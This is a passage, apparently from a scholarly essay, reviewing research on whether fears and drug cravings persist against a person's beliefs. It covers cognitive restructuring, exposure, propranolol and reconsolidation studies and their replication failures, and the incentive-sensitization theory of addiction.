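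Neither explanation covers a patient who shakes while her hand is in the box, even as she rates the chance of every feared outcome at zero. Her body may be responding to an expectation she cannot report, much as Sevenster's participants kept blinking harder after they stopped expecting a shock. Her fear would then be recalcitrant in the full sense, and it could still fade with practice, although she would have no stated belief left to correct. To find out how common such patients are, therapists would have to record a bodily measure of fear during the exercise and ask for ratings then, as well as before and after.

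## Arguing with beliefs in cognitive therapy

In exposure therapy, patients revise their expectations by finding out what happens. Cognitive therapy, which the psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed in the 1960s and 1970s, also uses reasoning to change them. In its best-known technique, cognitive restructuring, a patient picks out a distressing belief, weighs the evidence for and against it, and replaces it with one that fits the evidence better. This is the closest ordinary clinical practice comes to Brandt's "cognitive psychotherapy", although the patient has a therapist's help and considers evidence about her own life as well as general facts.

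### A thought record

Patients usually do this on a worksheet called a thought record. Suppose a woman who fears enclosed spaces has agreed to lie in a small wooden chamber with the door shut. She writes down the situation and the thought that frightens her, "I might suffocate". She rates her fear, then rates how strongly she believes the thought, at 64 out of 100. As evidence for the thought, she writes that her chest tightened and she felt short of air in a crowded lift last month. As evidence against it, she writes that the lift was stuck for twenty minutes and she neither fainted nor choked, that the chamber isn't airtight, and that her chest tightened before the lift doors had even closed. Lack of air can't have caused that, but fear could have. She then writes a replacement, "My chest will feel tight, but I will have enough air", and rates her belief in the original thought again, this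 time at 49.

The woman is invented. Her steps follow the procedure in *Imagery Rescripting Versus Cognitive Restructuring for Social Anxiety*, which took participants about 24 minutes. Her two belief ratings are averages from *Cognitive Restructuring Before Versus After Exposure* (Krause, Koerner and Antony, 2022). In that study, some people with claustrophobia had 15 minutes for a thought record. Others spent the time on a personality questionnaire, and their belief that they might suffocate fell only slightly, from 71 to 68.

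The technique is based on the claim that beliefs cause emotions. In Beck's model, as *Three Problems with the Theory of Cognitive Therapy* summarises it, distorted conscious thoughts produce and maintain the patient's distress, so correcting them should relieve it. If so, the woman should be less afraid of the chamber because she now thinks suffocation less likely.

Her fear of suffocating was never recalcitrant, however, because she thought that she might well suffocate. The same is true of most of the people in Krause's experiment, who initially rated their belief that they would suffocate at 74 to 79 on average, and that they would become trapped at 85 to 92. Restructuring therefore tests whether a fear shrinks when the belief supporting it weakens.

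### Whether the arguing is what helps

Hardly anyone doubts that cognitive therapy helps patients, but psychologists dispute whether it helps by changing what they believe. The therapy includes much besides argument, such as behavioural activation for depression, in which therapists get patients to plan and carry out activities they have given up. Dismantling trials are one way to find out which parts matter. *Are the parts as good as the whole?* describes them as comparing the full treatment with a version that lacks at least one element. If the missing element contributes to the benefit, patients who go without it should improve less.

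In the most influential trial of this kind, Jacobson, Dobson and colleagues (1996, *A component analysis of cognitive-behavioral treatment for depression*) randomly assigned 150 outpatients with major depression to three treatments. The first was behavioural activation alone. The second added training in changing "automatic thoughts", the fleeting judgements that accompany a low mood, such as "nobody here likes me". The third, the full therapy, also worked on the deeper assumptions that supposedly generate such thoughts. Patients who had only activation did as well as those who had the full therapy. Gortner, Gollan and colleagues (1998, *Cognitive-behavioral treatment for depression*) reported two years of follow-up on 137 participants, and according to Jacobson, activation also prevented relapse as well as the full therapy did.

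The trial had about 50 patients in each group, so it could have missed a small benefit of arguing with beliefs. *Efficacy and moderators of cognitive therapy versus behavioural activation* makes this criticism, but also cites a sufficiently large trial in which behavioural activation was not appreciably worse than cognitive therapy.

Longmore and Worrell (2007), in *Do we need to challenge thoughts in cognitive behavior therapy?*, reviewed this and other component studies and found little evidence that the specifically cognitive techniques made the therapy more effective. They also found insufficient evidence for a claim that patients improve quickly before therapists have introduced those techniques, a pattern that would be hard to explain with Beck's theory. Their broadest conclusion was that little empirical evidence supports the idea that changes in belief cause the improvement.

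Dismantling trials alone can't establish that last conclusion. Suppose a depressed man is sure that he will enjoy nothing, and his therapist persuades him to have lunch with an old friend. He enjoys it. He has lost a false belief without anyone arguing against it, and his mood may have lifted for that reason. *Three Problems with the Theory of Cognitive Therapy* allows for this, noting that each part of the treatment might be enough on its own to start the same process of change. Rehm (2009), in *Looking at the components of treatment for depression*, likewise denies that Jacobson's results must mean activation is the essential component.

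In *Common misconceptions about cognitive mediation of treatment change* (2008), Stefan Hofmann accused Longmore and Worrell of misunderstanding what it takes to show that belief change explains improvement. Worrell and Longmore replied in *Challenging Hofmann's negative thoughts* (2008) that he had misrepresented their main argument and that the findings he cited did not undermine their conclusions. Both sides have a point. Equal results with and without restructuring are evidence against the need to argue with beliefs, which is the question in Longmore and Worrell's title. But they are not evidence against belief change as the cause of improvement, because a treatment without restructuring can still change beliefs.

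More recently, researchers have tried to estimate how much each component contributes by pooling many trials in a component network meta-analysis, which compares treatment packages that share some components and differ in others. *Components and Delivery Formats of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* (2026) reports a result that favours argument. At about 48 weeks, cognitive restructuring was the only component associated with statistically significant improvements across several outcomes. Adding it lowered fatigue scores by 2.69 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.07 to 4.32) and depression scores by 0.65 (0.13 to 1.18). Behavioural activation appeared to help physical function slightly more than restructuring did.

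For depression treated over the internet, *Efficacy and moderators of cognitive therapy versus behavioural activation* cites a study with the opposite result, in which the activation component contributed to the benefit and the cognitive component did not. Both results may be right, since what patients with chronic fatigue believe about exertion may affect how much they dare to do. But such estimates rest partly on comparisons between trials, and trials that include cognitive restructuring may differ from the rest in other ways, such as the skill of the therapists. The estimates also don't show whether a component worked by changing beliefs.

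### Whether beliefs change before symptoms

If changes in belief cause recovery, they must come before it. To test this, researchers measure beliefs and symptoms repeatedly during treatment and check which change first.

Ehlers, Wiedemann and colleagues (2021), in *Processes of change in trauma-focused CBT*, followed patients in routine care for post-traumatic stress disorder session by session. The patients reported how they interpreted the trauma and its consequences, what their memories of it were like, and how they coped. Most of these measures changed before symptoms did. *Changes in cognitive processes and coping strategies precede changes in symptoms*, another paper on cognitive therapy for the disorder, reports the same order.

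This is better evidence than a correlation at the end of treatment, but it doesn't show cause. Patients weren't randomly assigned to change their beliefs, and better sleep, for example, might make a patient more hopeful one week and less troubled by memories the next.

In *More than doubling the clinical benefit of each hour of therapist time*, a trial for social anxiety, 34 patients had cognitive therapy in person, 34 had it over the internet and 34 waited. Improvement by mid-treatment in the processes that the therapy targets partly accounted for how much better the treated patients were at the end. But symptoms may also have eased by mid-treatment, so it is less certain than in the studies of trauma which changed first. Besides beliefs, the targeted processes include attention to oneself and the precautions people take against embarrassment, according to *Efficacy of Behavioral Experiments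 in Cognitive Therapy for Social Anxiety Disorder*.

Depressed patients' beliefs also change in treatments that hardly address them. *One year follow-up and mediation in cognitive behavioral therapy* compared that therapy with acceptance and commitment therapy, which mostly teaches patients to live with unpleasant thoughts, and found no sign that changes in dysfunctional attitudes explained improvement specifically in the cognitive treatment. The paper cites a meta-analysis by Cristea and colleagues in which cognitive therapy generally reduced dysfunctional thinking no more than other psychotherapies or antidepressants did, although one widely used questionnaire was an exception and most of the studies were poor. The comparison with antidepressants is the most telling, because a pill gives a patient no evidence about whether she is a failure. If she believes it less after taking one, her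 belief has probably followed her mood, whereas Beck's theory emphasises the effect of beliefs on mood. Beliefs may still affect mood, but a change of belief during therapy could be an effect of recovery.

### Arguing before exposure

A cleaner way to find out what argument contributes is to vary when people argue with a fear and when they test it. The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives a prediction. In the earlier example, three safe exposures at a learning rate of 0.3 lowered a patient's expectation of harm from 0.9 to 0.31, a fall of 0.59. Suppose that a thought record first brings it down to 0.4. The same three exposures then have these effects:

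0.4 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.4) = 0.28

0.28 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.28) = 0.20

0.20 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.20) = 0.14

The exposures now lower her expectation by only 0.26, but she ends at 0.14 instead of 0.31. According to the rule alone, arguing first helps her. On the inhibitory-learning account, though, arguing first reduces the surprise that could have strengthened the safety memory. Craske and her colleagues therefore advised against using cognitive techniques before or during exposure, although many treatment manuals include them at those points.

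Johnco and colleagues tested this with 249 adults who were anxious about public speaking and whose average age was 21. Each had a single intensive session of exposure, and the researchers measured their anxiety before it, after it and a week later. *Fear of public speaking can be conquered* (Dodd, 2025) reports that the tasks became harder until participants had to speak to an audience for ten minutes, unprepared, on a topic drawn from a hat.

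The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. Before speaking, the restructuring group said what they feared, such as the audience laughing, and answered questions about how likely this was and how they would cope if it happened. The behavioural-experiment group also named their fears, but treated each speech as a test of them and discussed the result afterwards. The third group gave speeches without explicitly discussing what they expected.

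Both groups that examined their expectations became less anxious than the group that only practised. Scores on the Social Phobia Scale, a questionnaire, fell by about 10 points in the restructuring group, 10 in the behavioural-experiment group and 4 in the practice group, according to the trial's *Supplementary Material*. On a second measure of social anxiety, the groups' improvements did not differ significantly. The main results were slightly better for behavioural experiments than for restructuring, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiments took less time.

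In the restructuring group, people's expectations fell by 16.9 points out of 100 during the argument and then, on average, did not fall at all during the speeches. In the behavioural-experiment group, they fell by 20.2 points from before each speech to after it. This supports the rule's prediction that argument leaves less for experience to change. The rule also predicts that people who argue first will end with lower expectations, but the behavioural experiments produced more change overall. The trial gives at most weak evidence that losing the surprise makes treatment less effective.

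The speeches may have added nothing partly because speeches sometimes go badly. The worked example sets λ at zero because no harm occurs, but an audience may well look bored. If a typical speech supports an expectation of about 0.5, someone whose expectation has already been lowered to 0.5 by argument has no prediction error to learn from. The averages plotted in the *Supplementary Material* roughly fit this, with expectations near 50 after either procedure. But the other group's learning rate would have to be much higher than 0.3 for one speech to bring them almost that far.

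The rule predicted the results better in Krause's claustrophobia experiment, where the feared outcome clearly did not happen. The 93 participants faced a wooden chamber for six five-minute trials. The hardest version was lying behind a latched door in a face mask, scarf and handcuffs. Half completed the thought record first. The others did nothing beforehand to reduce their expectations, but after the exposure they reviewed whether the feared outcome had occurred and what they had learned. Between the first trial and the last, belief that they would suffocate fell from 49 to 11 in the thought-record group and from 68 to 17 in the other. Both groups lost about a quarter of their remaining belief per trial. The thought-record group changed less and ended slightly lower, as the rule predicts.

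Their advantage had mostly disappeared a month later. Belief in suffocation had risen to 22 and 25, and the two groups did not differ significantly in symptoms or in peak fear on a test with a zipped sleeping bag and blankets. Peak fear had fallen from 73 to 32 among those who argued first and from 66 to 39 among the others. With about 45 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit of either order, but these results do not suggest that arguing first does harm.

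Neither experiment included people who only argued with their beliefs and never faced the situation, so neither can show how long the effect of argument alone would last. Johnco's data do give some evidence of its immediate effect on emotion. In the plotted averages, which seem to cover only some of the restructuring group, distress fell from about 60 to 49 during restructuring, before people could have learned anything from giving the speech. Beck's theory predicts this, but talking with a sympathetic therapist might also calm people without changing their beliefs.

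Arguing with a belief first seems to add little once people have had an experience and examined what it showed, but it may help by making them examine it. A speaker who gets through a speech can dismiss it as an exception, which is harder if she has said beforehand what would count against her fear. *Promoting Flexibility in Expectations*, a 2026 online trial, used behavioural experiments for this purpose. Participants wrote down an expectation and planned how to test it over three days. Argument can also persuade people to have the experience. Someone afraid of suffocating in a closed chamber can't learn that it has enough air if they won't go in. Krause and colleagues note that clinicians use argument to give patients the courage to start an exposure exercise and stay until the end.

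## Attempts to erase learned fear and craving by disrupting memory

Exposure and cognitive therapy both give patients evidence that their fear is mistaken. But if extinction leaves the original fear memory in place, as most researchers think, even good evidence may only suppress the fear for a while. Some researchers have therefore tried to weaken the memory by disrupting it around the time a person recalls it. One method uses a drug and gives the person hardly any new information. If it works, a fear can disappear while the person's beliefs about the danger stay the same.

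### The reconsolidation hypothesis

A new memory is fragile until it stabilizes through consolidation, a process in which neurons make new proteins. Memory researchers have known for decades that an established memory can become fragile again. *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans* (Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1968 experiment in which Misanin, Miller and Lewis taught animals to fear a cue, presented it again the next day, and immediately passed an electric current through the animals' brains. The animals no longer showed fear of the cue.

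The idea attracted wide interest after Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000) identified a possible mechanism in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*. They reminded rats of a consolidated fear, then infused anisomycin, a drug that stops cells making proteins, into the part of the amygdala thought to store such memories. This disrupted the fear. They proposed that retrieving a memory can make it unstable, so the brain has to store it again, a process called reconsolidation. Researchers think the memory remains open to change for up to about six hours.

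On this hypothesis, blocking reconsolidation weakens the original fear, so the fear should not return, even after a delay, a change of place or a new shock.

Anisomycin is too toxic to give people at the doses needed, so researchers have used two other methods. One is propranolol, a common heart drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline and may interfere indirectly with protein synthesis. The other is extinction training that begins soon after a reminder of the fear, on the theory that the brain will then update the original memory with the information that the cue is safe.

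### Propranolol and the startle blink

Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet (2009), in *Beyond extinction*, carried out the first successful test of propranolol on a conditioned fear in people. On the first day, participants saw two pictures of spiders, one of which was paired with shocks. On the second day, 20 participants took 40 milligrams of propranolol and 20 took a placebo before seeing the picture paired with shocks once, this time without a shock. Another 20 took propranolol but did not see the picture. On the third day, everyone saw both pictures ten times without shocks, received some unannounced shocks, and saw the pictures again.

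The researchers measured the startle blink and how strongly participants expected a shock. At the start of the third day, the placebo group still blinked harder at the picture that had come with shocks. This difference faded during extinction and returned after the new shocks. In the group that took propranolol and saw the reminder, the difference was already gone, and the new shocks did not bring it back. Participants who took propranolol without the reminder responded much like the placebo group, so the drug had not simply made people calmer.

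Compared with placebo, propranolol had no detectable effect on how strongly people said they expected a shock. People who no longer blinked harder at the picture still knew that it had come with shocks.

This is the reverse of Sevenster's instructed extinction experiment, in which people stopped expecting the shock but still blinked harder at the cue. Sevenster's result could mean that the blink and the expectation depend on the same learning, and that the blink is slower to change. But that would not explain a blink that disappears while the expectation remains, so the propranolol result, if it is sound, is better evidence that part of a learned fear is independent of what the person expects.

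A participant who expects a shock but does not flinch shows the opposite of a recalcitrant fear, because she lacks a fear that her belief would support. However, Kindt and colleagues did not ask participants how afraid they felt, so the experiment shows that a reflex can conflict with a belief, but not that a feeling can. They also acknowledge that they could not tell whether the drug had erased the memory or only made it impossible to retrieve.

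### Attempts to repeat the result

Kindt's laboratory in Amsterdam has repeated the finding several times. One experiment, *Pharmacologically induced amnesia for learned fear is time and sleep dependent* (Kindt and Soeter, 2018), compared propranolol with nadolol, which has similar effects on heart rate and blood pressure but hardly enters the brain. A week later, the startle response had fallen sharply in the propranolol group and risen in the nadolol group, so propranolol's effects on the heart probably do not explain the result. A Beijing study, *Propranolol-induced inhibition of unconditioned stimulus-reactivated fear memory prevents the return of fear* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2020), also reported success, using the outcome rather than the cue as the reminder.

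Some of the failures come from Kindt's own laboratory. Bos, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Noradrenergic blockade of memory reconsolidation*, gave 44 people propranolol before the reminder. Their startle response did not weaken, even during extinction, when it normally would. Schroyens, Beckers and Kindt (2017), in *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation*, gave the drug after the reminder. It had no effect whether the feared picture showed a spider or a gun, and extinction also failed. The fears in these two studies may have been unusually persistent, which makes the failures harder to interpret, but a treatment that erases fear should be most useful for persistent fears.

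In *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression*, Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues (2019) describe a preregistered experiment in Leuven, designed to test whether propranolol erases a memory or makes it temporarily irretrievable. The idea came from research on rats that had received a shock for leaving a white compartment. After a brief return to the compartment and a dose of a drug that blocks protein synthesis, the rats no longer avoided leaving it. But a second dose just before the test restored the avoidance, so the memory must have survived. Lithium chloride, which makes rats ill without blocking protein synthesis, had the same effects. One explanation is that how the animal felt on the drug had become part of the memory, so it could retrieve the memory only when it felt that way again.

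Chalkia and colleagues planned to test whether a second dose of propranolol would restore a fear that the first dose had removed. They tested 60 people in four groups, but the first dose had no lasting effect, so there was nothing to restore. People who took propranolol shortly before the final test blinked less during extinction, but new shocks revived their fear as much as anyone else's. Propranolol may therefore dampen the startle response while it is in the body without changing what people have learned. This can't explain the original result, which Kindt and colleagues obtained a day after the dose, but it could affect the results of studies that test people sooner.

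### Spider fear outside the laboratory

Soeter and Kindt (2015), in *An abrupt transformation of phobic behavior after a post-retrieval amnesic agent*, tested the method on people who had feared spiders since long before the experiment. Two groups spent about two minutes near a tarantula, then one took propranolol and the other a placebo. A third group, of 15 people, took propranolol without seeing the tarantula. The people who took propranolol after seeing the tarantula began to approach spiders instead of avoiding them, and some could touch or even hold one. The other two groups did not improve. The difference remained a year later.

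Avoidance changed before people described themselves as less afraid. Scores on a spider-fear questionnaire had not fallen 11 days after the treatment, but they had fallen by the three-month mark. Soeter and Kindt saw this as a challenge to cognitive behavioural therapy, because behaviour changed first and thoughts may have followed (Psychiatric News, 2015).

Evidence could still have played a part despite that order. A woman who has always run from spiders may well keep calling herself terrified of them until she has stood next to one several times without wanting to run. Her fear may have weakened without new information, but her opinion of how afraid she is might change only when she sees how she behaves.

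A 2018 meta-analysis, *Modulation of naturalistic maladaptive memories using behavioural and pharmacological reconsolidation-interfering strategies*, covered treatments for fears and other memories that people acquired outside the laboratory. It found that drugs had an average benefit of 0.71 standard deviations in studies of phobia and trauma, but it also notes that Soeter and Kindt's small study contributed disproportionately to that figure. *Propranolol versus Other Selected Drugs* reports that the trend favoured the placebo in a later double-blind trial by Elsey and Kindt, with 36 people who were afraid of spiders.

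### Whether people have to meet a spider again

The largest of the Amsterdam group's spider studies tested whether people need to encounter a spider again for the treatment to last. *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial* (Peters, Filmer and colleagues, 2025) reports this preregistered study of 69 people with diagnosed spider phobia. Each participant stood in front of an open terrarium with both hands on a glass box at its entrance while a researcher sprayed the tarantula with water to make it move. The encounter usually took about three minutes. Within five minutes, the participant took a pill.

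One group of 22 took propranolol, and a second group of 25 took a placebo. Both returned after two days for tests in which they got as close as they could to a tarantula and a house spider. A third group of 22 took propranolol but did not do the tests until four weeks later.

After two days, there was no convincing evidence that propranolol had worked better than the placebo. The results for approaching the tarantula were only 1.5 times as likely if propranolol had an effect as if it had none (a Bayes factor of 1.5). The two groups reported similar fear before encountering the spiders again, and both reported much less afterwards.

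The benefit of propranolol appeared later. Over the year, people who had taken it and met spiders after two days approached the tarantula more than the placebo group (Bayes factor 35) and more than the people who had waited four weeks (52). The evidence for a difference from the placebo group in self-reported fear was much weaker (2.3), and that difference was statistically meaningful only among people who stayed in the study for the whole year.

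If propranolol had erased the fear, a four-week delay should not have mattered, because participants would have found they were no longer afraid whenever they next met a spider. Peters and colleagues conclude that the treatment isn't enough by itself, and that people need to experience the change in their behaviour within days. This makes the method look more like exposure therapy, in which patients learn about their own reactions.

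But the experiment can't show that the early encounter matters because of propranolol. No group took a placebo and then waited four weeks, so meeting a spider soon after a frightening session with a tarantula might help even without the drug. The three minutes at the terrarium may also have worked as exposure by themselves, which would explain why the placebo group improved so much. Expectations could have helped too. Peters and colleagues cite an experiment by Siegel and Peterson in which people who wrongly believed they had taken propranolol approached a tarantula more than people who knew they had taken a placebo.

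Propranolol may not have had its usual effect on the body, since heart rate and blood pressure fell as much in the placebo group. Still, exposure and expectation don't easily explain why the propranolol group did better over the year, because both groups had the same encounters and did not know which pill they had taken.

### Extinction soon after a reminder

The second method requires no drug. Monfils and colleagues introduced it in 2009, reporting that rats' fear did not return after extinction if the extinction began within hours of a single reminder. *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms* (Schiller, Monfils and colleagues, 2009) then reported the same effect in people. On the first day, participants received a shock 37.5 per cent of the times they saw a coloured square. On the second day, one group saw the square once, waited ten minutes, and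 then had extinction training. A second group waited six hours after the reminder, and a third had no reminder. On the third day, only the ten-minute group showed no return of fear. When some participants came back a year later, new shocks revived the fear in the other groups but not in the ten-minute group.

The method is almost the same as ordinary extinction. People see the cue without a shock about as many times, but with a ten-minute gap after the first showing. If such a small change could permanently remove a fear, it would be easy to add to exposure therapy, and the study attracted a lot of attention.

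Even if the result had held, it would not have shown the same split as the propranolol experiment. Schiller and colleagues measured only skin conductance, which seems to follow people's expectations of shock closely, as Bos and colleagues point out. Elizabeth Phelps, one of the researchers, told The Psychologist that all the participants remembered that the square had come with shocks. But people can remember past shocks without expecting more.

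The Leuven group then repeated the experiment as a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed their plan and accepted it in principle before they collected the data. Chalkia and colleagues first used the criteria in the original article to exclude people who had not learned the fear or had not lost it during extinction. This excluded far more people than Schiller's team had reported. When they asked about the difference, they learned that the published criteria were wrong and received a corrected set.

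In 2018, Schiller's team published an addendum stating that they had tested 126 people in the main experiment, not 71. The experimenters had decided whom to exclude by looking at each person's skin conductance during data collection and analysis. The addendum included criteria meant to describe these decisions, but three of the participants they kept did not meet the criteria and nine of those they excluded did. In a second experiment, they had excluded 52 of 70 people.

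The replication used the corrected criteria. Chalkia and colleagues recruited 246 people and kept 124, half of whom saw the reminder. This sample gave them a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the average size found in earlier human studies. The fear returned in both groups. On a scale adjusted for how strongly each person reacted to the shocks, the difference in response between the two squares grew overnight by 0.21 in people who had seen the reminder and by 0.16 in those who had not. New shocks also revived the fear equally in both groups.

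Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020) reanalysed the data from Schiller's team in a verification report with the same main title as the original, *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms*. The reminder's advantage depended entirely on which participants the experimenters had chosen to exclude. When Chalkia's team applied any consistent exclusion rule instead, fear returned to a very similar degree with and without the reminder.

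Chalkia and colleagues count about as many successes as failures among other studies that used similar methods in people and animals. A 2016 meta-analysis by Kredlow and colleagues found a small to moderate benefit in people. However, only three of its human experiments tested whether fear returned with time, and of those, only Schiller's found that the reminder prevented it. Luyten and Beckers (2017), in *A preregistered, direct replication attempt of the retrieval-extinction effect*, also failed to repeat the original result in rats.

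One of the more encouraging studies, *Use of a Brief Fear Memory Reactivation Procedure for Enhancing Exposure Therapy* (Telch, York and colleagues, 2017), exposed people with phobias to live spiders or snakes. Those who had a brief reminder before the exposure were less afraid a month later than those who had the same reminder after it. Their fear also fell faster during the exposure, which the researchers had not expected. A later change in how the brain stores the memory would not obviously explain the faster fall. The reminder may simply have been a short first exposure that made the rest easier.

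### Whether the memory ever became unstable

Researchers who think the method can work explain the failures by saying that the reminder never made the memory unstable. They believe a memory becomes unstable only when the reminder differs from what the person expects, creating a prediction error. If the reminder goes on too long, the person begins to learn that the cue is safe, and ordinary extinction takes over. Older and stronger memories may need longer reminders, so a reminder long enough for a fear learned yesterday could be too short for a phobia that began in childhood.

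This is a reasonable idea, but Peters and colleagues point out that no measurement can yet confirm in a living person that a memory has become unstable. If researchers infer instability only from the treatment's success, no failure can count against the idea. Brandt's account of relevant information had the same weakness, because a fact that did not change a desire counted as irrelevant.

Researchers can test the explanation if they specify in advance which reminders should work. In *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022) tried to repeat their laboratory's earlier finding that propranolol works after a reminder with one surprise, but not after a reminder with none or several. This time, propranolol did not work after one surprise either. But the comparison groups did not show lasting fear, so it is unclear what the result means.

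Animal studies offer a more direct test because researchers can examine the brain. In *Lack of Effect of Propranolol on the Reconsolidation of Conditioned Fear Memory*, researchers at Cambridge failed to disrupt a fear of a sound with propranolol, even after they made the reminder more surprising. They then measured Shank, a protein at the connections between neurons that tends to break down when a memory becomes unstable, and found that the reminder had not affected it. This supports the explanation that propranolol failed in these animals because the memory stayed stable, but it also means that a reminder designed to produce surprise had failed to make the memory unstable. A stricter test would be to find a reminder that reliably breaks down Shank, then see whether propranolol removes the fear. If the fear remained, a stable memory could no longer explain the failure.

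A direct replication of Schiller's experiment avoids much of this difficulty. Chalkia and colleagues argue that there is little point in looking for the special conditions under which an effect occurs until someone can repeat it under the original conditions.

### Reconsolidation and drug craving

Researchers have used both methods to treat addiction, because cues such as a needle or the smell of smoke can produce craving long after a person has stopped using a drug. *Retrieval-Extinction and Relapse Prevention* describes a study in which Xue and colleagues (2012) reduced drug-seeking in rodents by giving them a reminder before extinction. The study also included people in treatment for heroin addiction. *A critical perspective on updating drug memories* (Noël, 2023) reports that a reminder ten minutes before each extinction session made heroin cues produce less craving for up to 180 days.

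The patients learned nothing new about heroin or its effects from the reminder. If the result is sound, the timing of an experience can affect how much it weakens a craving, even when its content stays the same. But the study measured how much people craved heroin when they encountered cues for it, not whether they went back to using it. Another reason for caution is that Schiller's result, which came from the same method, failed to replicate, although the method may work differently for drugs. Kredlow's meta-analysis found that in animals the method had a large benefit for memories of rewards but no significant benefit for fear.

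A later trial with smokers did measure drug use. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* reports that one group watched a video about smoking before extinction on two consecutive days, while the other watched a neutral video. Over the following month, the first group smoked fewer cigarettes a day. At the end of the month, they also had less carbon monoxide in their breath, which is harder to misreport than a cigarette count. The effect on craving was modest and appeared mainly at the last test, so the trial gives stronger evidence of reduced smoking than of reduced craving.

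Results with propranolol have been less consistent. Noël describes studies in which people who used cocaine or several drugs read a personal account of their drug use and took propranolol around the same time. Afterwards they reported less craving, and in some cases their heart rate and blood pressure rose less in response to drug cues, but in the cocaine study the reduction in craving did not last. Among smokers, one study found that propranolol reduced later craving, while another found that a single dose had no effect on physical or emotional responses to smoking cues. In a further study, it did not reduce relapse among people dependent on nicotine.

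Propranolol may also affect more than the emotional part of a memory. Noël cites a study in which abstinent heroin users who took propranolol before recalling a list of words later remembered fewer of the words related to heroin. They lost the kind of knowledge that Kindt's participants kept. Researchers who report less craving after propranolol should therefore also test what people remember and believe about the drug they craved, since a change in either might explain the weaker desire.

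## Craving in addiction despite known harm

People addicted to a drug often know that it is damaging their health, and some still crave it years after they stopped taking it. Such a craving conflicts with a person's beliefs only if she sees nothing good in the drug, neither pleasure nor relief from withdrawal. A smoker who enjoys her cigarettes, for example, can crave one without contradicting her belief that smoking harms her. In 1993, the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed the incentive-sensitization theory, which explains how someone could crave a drug she sees nothing good in.

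*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews evidence against researchers' earlier view that people start taking drugs for pleasure and continue to avoid withdrawal. People become addicted to nicotine, which gives little pleasure, and to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. Many also relapse months or years after detoxification, when withdrawal is long over.

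### "Wanting" and "liking"

The theory distinguishes the motivational pull of a reward or its cue, which Robinson and Berridge call "wanting", from the pleasure of receiving the reward, which they call "liking". The quotation marks indicate that both can occur without awareness. Ordinary wanting is a conscious desire that depends on what a person expects to get. Berridge writes in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that "wanting" usually adds urgency to conscious desires, but that a person can also "want" something without consciously desiring it.

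In the 1980s, most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, produced the pleasure of rewards. Berridge and his colleagues tested this by watching rats' faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. The researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the parts of the brain that process reward. The rats stopped eating, drinking or pursuing anything, but they still licked their lips when someone put sugar solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without seeming to like it more.

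The theory also involves sensitization, an increase in a drug's effect with repeated use. In susceptible people, repeated bouts of drug use make the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and its cues, and this can last for years after they stop. If dopamine produces "wanting" but not "liking", these people will feel more and more drawn to the drug without enjoying it more. The "wanting" comes in bursts, when they see a cue or vividly imagine taking the drug, and stress can intensify it.

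Someone who follows Brandt's procedure and vividly pictures what heroin has done to her life may also picture the heroin. If the theory about imagination is right, these reminders could sometimes trigger the craving they are supposed to weaken.

### Evidence from people

Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which drugs that suppress dopamine reduced how much people wanted rewards but not how much they liked them. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, also give sugar and milkshakes normal ratings for pleasantness, even when they are apathetic about getting them.

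Some strong evidence comes from the treatment of Parkinson's disease. Without medication, patients are less likely than other people to misuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. But up to 45 per cent of those who take dopamine agonists, which directly stimulate dopamine receptors, may experience strong new urges, and some begin to gamble, shop, binge on food or pursue sex compulsively. Other patients take far more than the prescribed dose of L-dopa, another Parkinson's medicine, and visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. They do not necessarily like the medicine more than other patients do. In one study of patients who misused L-dopa, those who reported wanting it more compulsively released more dopamine after a dose, but dopamine release was unrelated to how much they liked it.

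These patients took the medicine to treat a disease, not for pleasure, and they started gambling without anyone persuading them that it was worthwhile. A drug can therefore create a strong desire for something without changing what a person knows about it. But many patients on the same medicine have no such urges, which Robinson and Berridge attribute to differences in susceptibility.

In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it remained high and stable. This also fits the theory that "wanting" can grow while "liking" stays the same. But these drinkers still saw something good in alcohol, so their desire was not recalcitrant, though it may have become far stronger than the pleasure justified. Robinson and Berridge say that only a few people with addictions report no longer getting significant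 pleasure from a drug they still want. If those people also expect no relief from it, their craving conflicts with what they believe.

In an experiment that the review describes, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too weak to produce any feeling or detectable change in the heart and circulation, and the users said that both buttons were worthless. They often insisted that they were trying both equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. They were not acting against a known fact, because they wrongly believed that this button delivered a placebo. But the cocaine influenced their choices without influencing what they thought they were choosing, and better information about the drug probably would not have changed that.

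### Rats attracted to an electrified rod

If "wanting" is independent of "liking", it should be possible to make an animal "want" something that only hurts it. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, tried this with rats. They used a virus to make neurons in the central amygdala sensitive to light, so that a laser could activate them through an optical fibre. Control rats had the same surgery, but their virus did not make the neurons respond to light. A metal rod wrapped in electrified wire stuck out into the chamber, and the laser switched on whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod.

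The control rats touched the rod once or twice and then kept as far away as they could. They often kicked bedding towards it, as rats do when defending themselves against a predator. The rats with light-sensitive neurons took an average of five shocks in the first 20-minute session, seven in the second and eight in the third. They flinched at each shock as the controls did, but soon returned to hover over the rod, sniff it and sometimes chew it.

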